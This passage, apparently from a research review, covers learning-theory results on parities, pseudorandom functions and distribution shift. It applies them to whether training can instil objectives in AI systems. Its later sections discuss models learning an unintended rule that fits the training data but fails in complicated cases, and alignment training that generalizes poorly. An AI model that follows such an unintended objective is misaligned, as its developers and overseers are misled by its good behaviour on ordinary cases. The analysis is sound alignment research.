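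Learning a junta takes time polynomial in 2^k, which is unavoidable because the learner has to find the label for every combination of the k relevant coordinates. A learner with adaptive queries can learn sums of a small number of parities (with accuracy measured on uniform inputs) and finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time. It is unknown whether non-adaptive queries are enough for these two classes.

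A learner can also compare consecutive inputs from a random walk, in which each input differs from the previous one in a single random coordinate. For a parity, the label changes exactly when that coordinate is relevant. A walk over 100 coordinates takes about 519 steps on average to change each one at least once, which reveals the whole support even if all the inputs are dense. Medvedev and colleagues treat random walks as a special case of R-DS-PAC. Cornacchia and Mossel ask whether such data would also help gradient descent, which doesn't normally compare consecutive examples.

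### Cryptographic limits

Polynomial-size circuits are missing from the upper rows of the table because some of them compute *pseudorandom functions*. In a family of these, a secret key of n bits selects one function, and anyone who has the key can compute it quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips, even if it chooses the inputs. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build these families from any *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

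Pseudorandom functions stay hard to learn under any training distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample without the key. If an efficient learner could predict such a function, one could test an unknown function by generating the training inputs, requesting their labels, running the learner and checking its prediction on a new input. On a truly random function, the prediction would be right half the time, since the labels of other inputs contain no information about the new one. A noticeably higher success rate on the pseudorandom function would distinguish it from a random one, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out.

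Parities look random to a statistical query learner only on dense inputs, but a pseudorandom function has no region of simpler inputs where a learner could start. Drawing the training distribution at random or letting the learner choose its queries adaptively doesn't help, so circuits remain hard at every level of the hierarchy. Circuits become easy in the f-PDS version only because the training distribution can then contain the key.

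Kharitonov proved in 1993 that even constant-depth circuits are hard to learn with adaptive queries, though Medvedev and colleagues note that the assumptions behind such results are not always standard. They consider the evidence stronger for circuits of threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum with a fixed value, as a simple neuron does. Four layers of these gates can compute pseudorandom functions. In 2022, Chen and colleagues extended this kind of hardness to real-valued neural networks of depth 5 or 6 with Gaussian inputs.

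### When training on the test distribution fails

Pseudorandom functions also give a provable case where training on the test distribution is the wrong choice. Earlier studies found that a mismatch can help a given learning method, but a better method might have done equally well without it. In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) therefore compares training distributions using the best efficient learner for each. If one-way functions exist, there is a class of functions that an efficient learner can learn from some training distribution, but no efficient learner can learn it from inputs drawn from the test distribution.

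The construction starts from pseudorandom functions with n-bit keys and n-bit inputs, and changes each function on n of the 2^n inputs so that its values on them are the bits of the key. With n = 100, a learner that trains only on these 100 inputs has the complete key after about 519 examples on average, and can then compute the function everywhere. A uniform input is one of the 100 with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁹, so a learner that trains on uniform inputs sees only labels that look random and does no better than guessing on uniform test inputs. Both distributions are easy to sample, and the one limited to the 100 inputs is the same for every key.

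The limit on running time is essential because a learner with unlimited time could try every key. There are only 2^100 possible keys, so a modest number of uniform examples contains enough information to predict the function accurately. As with parities, the mismatch reduces the computation needed to learn the function but not the information needed.

Pérez-Guijarro also proves a version in which each class contains only one function and the frequencies of the training inputs encode instructions for computing it. This resembles the cheating in f-PDS. The distribution formally depends only on the class and not on the target, but that restriction has no effect when the class has a single member.

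Pérez-Guijarro notes that the construction relies on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural examples exist. Juntas on about log d coordinates are a good candidate. They are learnable from a distribution fixed for the class, and according to Medvedev and colleagues, researchers believe they are hard in the PAC model even without label noise. But their hardness is a separate assumption that nobody has derived from the existence of one-way functions. It is also unknown whether one-way functions are necessary for a result of this kind.

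### The open question about standard networks

Most of the positive results in the hierarchy concern specially designed algorithms or networks, so Medvedev and colleagues pose an open question about ordinary training. Suppose a neural network of size s can represent the target, and someone who knows the target can choose the training distribution. Can standard gradient descent on a standard network always learn the target, with time and examples polynomial in d and s? "Standard" here means a usual activation function and starting weights drawn from a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian, that doesn't depend on the target.

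This rules out a network built to decode messages from the frequencies of its inputs. The training distribution would have to make the labels themselves easier to learn from, as biased inputs do for parities. A positive answer would also have to cover pseudorandom functions, since small neural networks can compute them. Someone who knows the key would have to find inputs whose labels lead gradient descent to the function step by step, and it is unclear whether such inputs exist.

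The intermediate results of Section 6 don't answer the question, because it allows only the inputs to change. Medvedev and colleagues hope that work on the question will show which properties make a training distribution useful, and so help with selecting data in practice.

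## What uniform-input hardness says about objectives learned from real data

The hardness theorems describe what gradient descent can learn from inputs with a known distribution. To use them as evidence about AI systems, one has to add assumptions about what these systems learn and from which data. Here an *objective* is the criterion by which a trained system chooses between possible actions. An argument that training can't produce certain objectives could run as follows:

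1. Gradient descent behaves like a statistical query learner.
2. Some possible objectives are parity-like. They depend on many features at once, and a system that gets only some of the features right does no better than one that gets none.
3. The training inputs look uniform on those features.
4. The training data contain no easier examples that reveal the features.
5. Training therefore can't instil such objectives.

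Whether a dataset's inputs are uniform and whether it contains easier examples are separate questions. If 1% of the inputs are sparse, every feature is still almost balanced overall, but the sparse inputs can reveal which features the parity depends on.

| premise | what the results on bias, order and perturbation do to it |
|---|---|
| gradient descent behaves like an SQ learner | leave it alone; the known exceptions need unusual networks or very high precision |
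| some objectives are parity-like | leave it alone |
| inputs look uniform on the relevant features | show that the argument depends on it, since a suitable bias makes parities easy |
| no easier examples reveal the features | show that a small share of sparse inputs, or partial answers, can be enough |

The results on biased inputs are compatible with the first premise because a statistical-query (SQ) learner can find the support of a 20-parity from 100 queries when the inputs are biased.

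One version of the argument does not assume uniform inputs. Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn under every training distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample without the key, so an equally complex objective would also be too hard to learn unless someone who knew the key prepared the data. But such an objective would look random to anyone without the key, so it probably does not describe anything a developer would try to teach.

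### Whether objectives resemble parities

Hardness results for parities apply to learned objectives only by analogy. A parity depends on a fixed list of input coordinates and gives every input a correct label. Nobody has a comparable list of the features an AI system's objective depends on, and training rewards text or actions, which only partly reflect an objective.

Many plausible objectives also differ from parities in being *monotone*. A rule that weighs considerations for and against an action is monotone if an additional consideration in favour never makes the action less attractive. For a monotone rule on uniform inputs, the average product of the label and a feature equals the probability that changing the feature changes the label. Whenever the feature decides the outcome, the label has the same sign as the feature, and in all other cases the contributions cancel. Every feature that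 often decides the label is therefore visibly correlated with it, even when the inputs are unbiased.

If the label is the majority vote of 21 relevant features out of 100, each relevant feature decides the label when the other 20 are evenly split, which happens for 17.6% of uniform inputs. The average product of a relevant feature and the label is therefore 0.176, and by the Hoeffding calculation from Section 2, about 2,100 examples are enough to find all 21 features. In a 21-parity, this average is zero even though changing a relevant feature always changes the label.

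Some natural rules have parity-like parts. For example, "investigate when the two reports disagree" is a 2-parity of the reports. It is harder to think of a natural rule whose output flips whenever any one of 20 features changes, although a complicated objective could contain such a term alongside simpler ones.

The answer also depends on which features the learner starts with. For a network that already represents disagreement between reports as a single feature, the rule above is a 1-parity. Similarly, in the experiment with hints in Section 6, a 12-parity became a 2-parity once the network received the product of the first 11 relevant coordinates. A language model that has already learned many concepts may therefore need to combine only a few of them to represent an objective that would be very complicated as a function of individual words.

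### Low-order statistics in text

Gradient descent has a signal to start from if the label covaries with single features or small groups of features. Language models learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word), so the label is part of the text and researchers can measure these covariances directly. The covariance between a token and the one n places earlier is the same kind of first-order signal as the covariances in Section 2.

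*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measures how the strongest of these covariances shrinks with distance. It falls roughly like n^(−β), with β = 0.88 in TinyStories, a collection of model-written short stories, and β = 0.94 in a set of Wikipedia articles. With P tokens of text, the sampling error is of order 1/√P, so the number of tokens needed to detect the covariance at distance n grows roughly like n^(2β). At ten times the distance, a learner needs about 58 times as much text in TinyStories and 76 times as much in Wikipedia. This growth is a power law with a small exponent, whereas the computation needed to learn a parity from uniform inputs grows by a factor of order d with each additional relevant coordinate while k is small.

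Language models seem to depend on these correlations. Cagnetta and colleagues combined β with a second measured exponent, γ, which describes how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context grows. From β and γ alone, they predicted that the avoidable part of the prediction error falls as P^(−γ/(2β)), which is P^(−0.185) for TinyStories and P^(−0.141) for Wikipedia. The transformers they trained had learning curves close to both predictions.

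Cagnetta and colleagues test the theory only at distances of up to a few tens of tokens and leave open whether it holds for the largest models and datasets. Detectable pairwise correlations may not be strictly necessary for learning, since convolutional networks trained on a simple artificial language learn more from limited data than the theory predicts. The strongest covariance in a text also carries little information about any particular feature, such as whether a speaker is honest.

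Models of very different designs pick up these statistics in the same order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions were closest to the overall frequencies of words early in training, then to the frequencies of word pairs, and then to those of longer sequences. Word frequency, the frequency of short sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models assigned to words.

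That figure is strong evidence that text is far from uniform, but it is an average over ordinary words. An objective that affects a model's behaviour only in rare situations could lie entirely in the remaining 2%.

### Low-order statistics in images

Image classifiers learn in a similar order. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes how a simple classifier first separates the classes by their average images, then uses the covariances between pixels, and only later uses correlations among three or more pixels. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same order in networks that learn to remove noise from images, which start using the higher-order correlations only after about 1,000 training steps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the findings on text and images are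 closely related because the frequencies of short token sequences correspond to the averages, covariances and higher moments of the vectors that represent the tokens.

A network may learn simple statistics first without needing them. To test whether networks need them, Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, edited image datasets so that every class had the same average image. They measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a network needs more data to reach a low error. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the edit increased this area by 19% for a basic multilayer network, 10% for a modern image transformer, and 2% for a modern convolutional network. The 2% increase was about the size of the measurement error.

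First-order differences between classes therefore make learning faster, but these networks can learn without them. A biased parity is different, because removing the bias makes learning impractical for large k. The experiment doesn't show how well networks would learn if both first-order and second-order differences were missing. Quirke and Belrose also tried several ways of removing the differences in covariance, with mixed results. Their exact method edits each class differently, which can add new information about the class, and some networks had a lower error than on the original images.

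Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, come closest to testing the uniformity premise on real images. They split each image into waves of different frequencies. The waves' amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and their phases (positions) carry higher-order structure, including edges. If two classes differ only in their phases, no classifier can separate them by their means or covariances.

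For artificial inputs with N pixels and equal variance at all frequencies, Ricci and colleagues prove that a single neuron trained by SGD can't find such a difference in far fewer than N³ steps. This is the rate for an information exponent of 4 (Section 5). For a 16 × 16 patch, N = 256 and N³ is about 17 million.

Natural images don't have equal variance at all frequencies, since the slow, large-scale waves are much stronger than the fine ones. To see whether this matters, Ricci and colleagues trained networks to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace in three versions of the data:

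| version | information in the amplitudes | start of learning |
|---|---|---|
| original images | differs between the classes | fast |
| all amplitudes set to 1 | none | much slower |
| natural amplitudes, with the same statistics in both classes | doesn't distinguish the classes | clearly faster than with amplitudes of 1 |

In the last version the amplitudes contain no information about the class, yet they still speed up learning. The pattern also appeared in a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two datasets of everyday photographs. The proposed explanation is that the network quickly aligns with the strongest waves in the images and, if the informative wave is among them, finds it as a by-product. The calculation suggests the number of steps then grows only slightly faster than N. Ricci and colleagues state this as a conjecture because they didn't compute one quantity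 that a full proof requires.

Real data can thus violate the uniformity premise even when no simple statistic correlates with the label. But in their formula, the initial signal grows with the square of the informative wave's own variance. If that wave is weak, strong waves elsewhere don't speed up learning, and the task stays about as hard as with equal variances.

### Relevant features that stay balanced

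The evidence on text and images shows that real data have plenty of structure, but the particular features an objective depends on may still be unbiased. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, suggests that patterns explainable by low-order statistics may be favoured in real data, either by nature or by the way people collect the data. This is only a suggestion, and it concerns the patterns models usually learn, not every objective someone might want to teach.

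A few balanced features can remove every first-order signal from a parity, even when its other features are strongly biased. Suppose 18 of the relevant features in a 20-parity have mean 0.95 and the other two have mean zero. The average product of the label with any single feature then contains at least one factor of zero, so it vanishes. The first signal appears in the average product of the label with both balanced features. With 100 features there are only 4,950 pairs to check, so this case is still easy.

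A learner generally gets no signal until it has found all the balanced relevant features at once. If 5 of the 20 relevant features are balanced and the other 15 have mean 0.95, the product of the 5 balanced ones agrees with the label in 73% of cases, while the product of any other five features agrees in 50%. If half of all 100 features are balanced, there are 2.1 million groups of five balanced features to consider. With 10 balanced relevant features, there are 10 billion groups of ten. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on how many relevant features are balanced, and the strongly biased ones add little. Correlations between the relevant features can restore a signal, as they do in Daniely and Malach's data, but correlations with irrelevant features can mislead a learner that ranks features one at a time.

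Weak bias causes similar problems because the signal shrinks exponentially with k. The next table applies the calculation in Section 2 to 100 features that all have the same mean. It shows the largest parity whose support a learner can find from first-order signals.

| mean μ | a billion examples | a trillion examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | k = 4 | k = 6 |
| 0.5 | k = 12 | k = 17 |
| 0.9 | k = 63 | k = 96 |

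When features have a mean of 0.1, a thousand times more data adds only two features to the largest parity that can be learned. Real features are rarely exactly balanced, but a small imbalance like this does little to make large parities learnable. Strong bias in nearly all the relevant features would help, but no study has measured this bias for anything resembling an objective.

### What theorems about structured distributions add

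Two recent theorems address the more general question of whether realistic distributions make learning easier. Both use the PAC model from Section 7, which normally requires a learner to succeed on every input distribution, including those that no efficient process could sample from.

*Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2026) requires a learner to succeed only on *samplable* distributions, those that an efficient algorithm can generate. The paper proves that this can reduce the number of examples needed from exponential to polynomial. In its construction, functions in the class may assign any labels to inputs in a large set H, but must assign 0 to all other inputs. A learner facing an arbitrary distribution may have to see a large part of H before it can predict anything.

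The set of inputs H is chosen to have no pattern that a small generator could exploit. Such a generator can produce points in H mainly by storing them individually, so almost all the probability it places on H falls on a limited number of points. The learner memorises the labels of the examples it sees and answers 0 for everything else. Suppose that the inputs have 100 bits, the generator has 1,000 logic gates and the allowed error is of order 1%. H can then contain about 3 × 10²⁷ inputs, yet the learner needs only about 100 million examples, ignoring constant factors.

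This first theorem relies on no unproved assumptions, but no small circuit can compute the functions in its class. For functions that small circuits can compute, Blanc and colleagues prove a similar gap in computing time, assuming that one-way functions exist and that some set like H also has an efficient membership test. The second assumption is new and would imply P ≠ NP, so it probably won't be proved soon.

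The theorems support the general idea that worst-case hardness can come from distributions that never occur in practice. But they don't help with parities, because uniform inputs are among the easiest to sample, requiring only d coin flips each. The learner also succeeds by memorising, so it learns no rule it could apply to unfamiliar inputs.

Another weakness of the theory is that most of its efficient learning algorithms assume independent features, while the features in real data are correlated. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2025) shows how to extend an algorithm that works on a family of simple distributions, such as product distributions, to any distribution that a decision tree of depth t can divide into simple pieces. In medical data, for instance, features might be nearly independent among patients of the same age group and sex,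 but strongly correlated over the whole population.

For each candidate tree, the extended algorithm divides the training data among the leaves, runs the original algorithm on each part, and tests the combined predictor on separate data. It then keeps the best predictor. It doesn't need to find how the distribution really divides into pieces, which the paper proves is impossible from random examples alone. With d features and trees of depth t, the running time is d^(O(t)). If the constant in the exponent is 1, then with 100 features, a depth of 3 takes about a million steps and a depth of 10 takes about 10²⁰.

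The theorem preserves tolerance to noise, so it could extend the method for noisy parities on biased inputs to data in which the biases differ from leaf to leaf. But it requires an efficient algorithm for the inputs at a single leaf, and nobody knows one for noisy parities when those inputs are uniform. The procedure also searches over trees explicitly, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent does anything similar.

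Nathan Srebro, one of the researchers behind positive distribution shift, has proposed a much stronger claim. In the abstract of his talk *Is A Good Input Distribution All You Need?*, he argues that "perhaps all functions are easy" and that difficulty comes from the input distribution. This is a conjecture, and its version for standard networks is the open question at the end of Section 7.

If the conjecture is true, a good training distribution exists for each target, but finding it might require already knowing the target. The hardness argument is about the data that developers actually use. A proof of the conjecture would therefore refute the claim that some objectives are impossible to instil with any data, but ordinary data might still fail to instil them.

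### How far language-model training is ordered

Even if most training inputs look uniform on the relevant features, a small share of easier examples may be enough for learning. By the calculation in Section 4, an unsorted dataset of a billion examples reveals the support of a 20-parity over 100 features if about 0.7% of the inputs are sparse. If the training procedure groups the sparse inputs together, about 0.005% is enough.

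Language-model developers usually shuffle the data for *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) describes the usual practice as a single pass over a very large collection of text. Some developers also order the data on a larger scale. The developers of Llama 3 changed the mix of sources during pretraining, OLMo 2 had a later stage with a higher share of high-quality text, and Olmo 3 added a stage for long documents. These stages are based on quality and length, which are not the same as difficulty. Reinforcement learning can follow difficulty more closely, as with AdaBack in Section 6.

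Elgaar and Amiri tested whether sorting pretraining data by difficulty helps. They trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using the same text samples in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted samples by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. With random order, gradients were noisier in models of up to 70 million parameters, and signs of instability appeared late in training in models of up to 160 million. By 410 million parameters, the differences were small. All the models went through the same sequence of phases, and data order mainly affected how long each phase lasted.

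These results suggest that large models don't need a curriculum to learn ordinary language, but they don't test the method from Section 3. The samples that came first often contained computer code and specialised vocabulary, so they were simple only by the chosen measures. Sorting also changed when each source appeared in training. Next-token prediction already provides low-order signals, so a curriculum may have had little to add.

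Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, studied the order of skills in *fine-tuning*, the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of examples. They did 761 training runs with 12 models, on skills from competition mathematics. Changing which skill came first changed accuracy by at most 0.062. Two repeats of that comparison gave differences of 0.010 in the same direction and 0.015 in the opposite direction. Doubling the data reliably raised accuracy by about 0.046. Mixing two skills gave better results than training on one after the other, but about three quarters of that advantage arose because models trained on one skill after the other forgot the first.

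Order had a much larger effect when the data was inconsistent. Chen and colleagues randomly split a dataset in half and wrote the answers in each half using a different convention, both correct. Training on the halves in sequence instead of mixing them barely changed accuracy. But it changed how often the models used one of the conventions by 0.27 in one case and 0.44 in another, compared with 0.005 when both halves followed the same convention. The effect disappeared when the training inputs specified which convention to use. The inconsistency was artificial, and the experiments covered only mathematics. Still, these experiments are a closer analogy to learning objectives than most work on parities, because a model's choice between two conventions doesn't depend on its ability to follow either.

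The composition of the data probably matters more than its order. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exam with 90% of its questions on European history and 10% on Chinese history. If the error in each subject is inversely proportional to study time, the best split of that time is 75% to 25%, which gives 20% less overall error than a 90% to 10% split. The gain comes from the diminishing returns of studying each subject and is modest compared with the effect of bias on parities, but it requires no special structure in the subjects.

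Shuffled text also seems to contain its own easier tasks. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked when models from four families learned 91 simple tasks during pretraining. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals. The models learned the tasks in similar orders (the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.81) and usually learned combined tasks after their components.

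This is the order we would expect if simpler skills help models learn more complex ones, as in a staircase. But combined tasks could also come later just because they are harder, and the study didn't remove the components from the training data to distinguish between these explanations. Accuracy on combinations that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout the period studied, up to a trillion tokens.

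### Easy examples that teach a different rule

Easier examples can also lead a network to learn the wrong rule. In Section 3, the polynomial f₃ correctly labeled 99.9% of biased inputs but did no better than chance on uniform ones. If the same is true of objectives, a system trained mostly on simple cases could act as intended in nearly all of them while following a rule that fails in complicated cases.

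*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes a direct test in which transformers were trained on artificial sequences. In some sequences the next symbol depended only on the previous one, and in others it depended on the previous three. The transformers learned the simple pattern even when it was rare. As the share of simple sequences increased, the transformers took longer to learn the complex pattern and tended to apply the simple one to both kinds of sequence. Larger batches reduced the problem because each contained a larger number of complex sequences.

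More data can correct a rule that is too simple. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026), a network switches from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature when the improvement in its predictions outweighs the added complexity. That improvement adds up over all the examples, so it grows with the dataset. But the theory also predicts that more data sometimes does harm, because the network starts using complex features that are unreliable outside the training data.

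### Evidence from alignment training

Experiments on the behaviour of language models give more direct evidence about objectives, though they measure only what the models do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

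This resembles a positive distribution shift, since training on data unlike the test worked better overall than training on data like it. Strictly, though, a distribution shift changes only the inputs and keeps the labelling rule. Here the task changed from acting well to giving advice, and documents that explain why a model should act a certain way are more like the partial answers in Section 6 than like biased inputs. The models had also been pretrained, so they may already have represented the relevant concepts. The experiments therefore show that the choice of data affects how widely good behaviour generalizes, but not that any of the objectives was parity-like or that biased inputs made one learnable.

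In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic about alignment training in general. He writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The failures Lindsey describes differ from what the hardness theorems predict when an objective is too hard for gradient descent to learn. A network that can't find the support of a parity stays at chance on fresh examples from its own training distribution. In Lindsey's cases, training does change behaviour, but the change doesn't carry over to other situations. A network trained only on sparse inputs fails on dense ones in a similar way (Section 3). If the analogy holds, the practical difficulty is more that several rules fit the training data and gradient descent learns the wrong one than that it finds nothing to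 learn.

Anything that makes an objective easier to learn can also make unintended objectives easier to learn. The calculations with biased inputs depend on the support, the bias and the labels, not on whether a developer wants the resulting rule. When the training labels fit an unintended rule as well as the intended one, adding more simple examples of the same kind strengthens the signal for both. Only examples on which the two rules disagree can separate them, and for f₃ these made up about 0.1% of the biased inputs.
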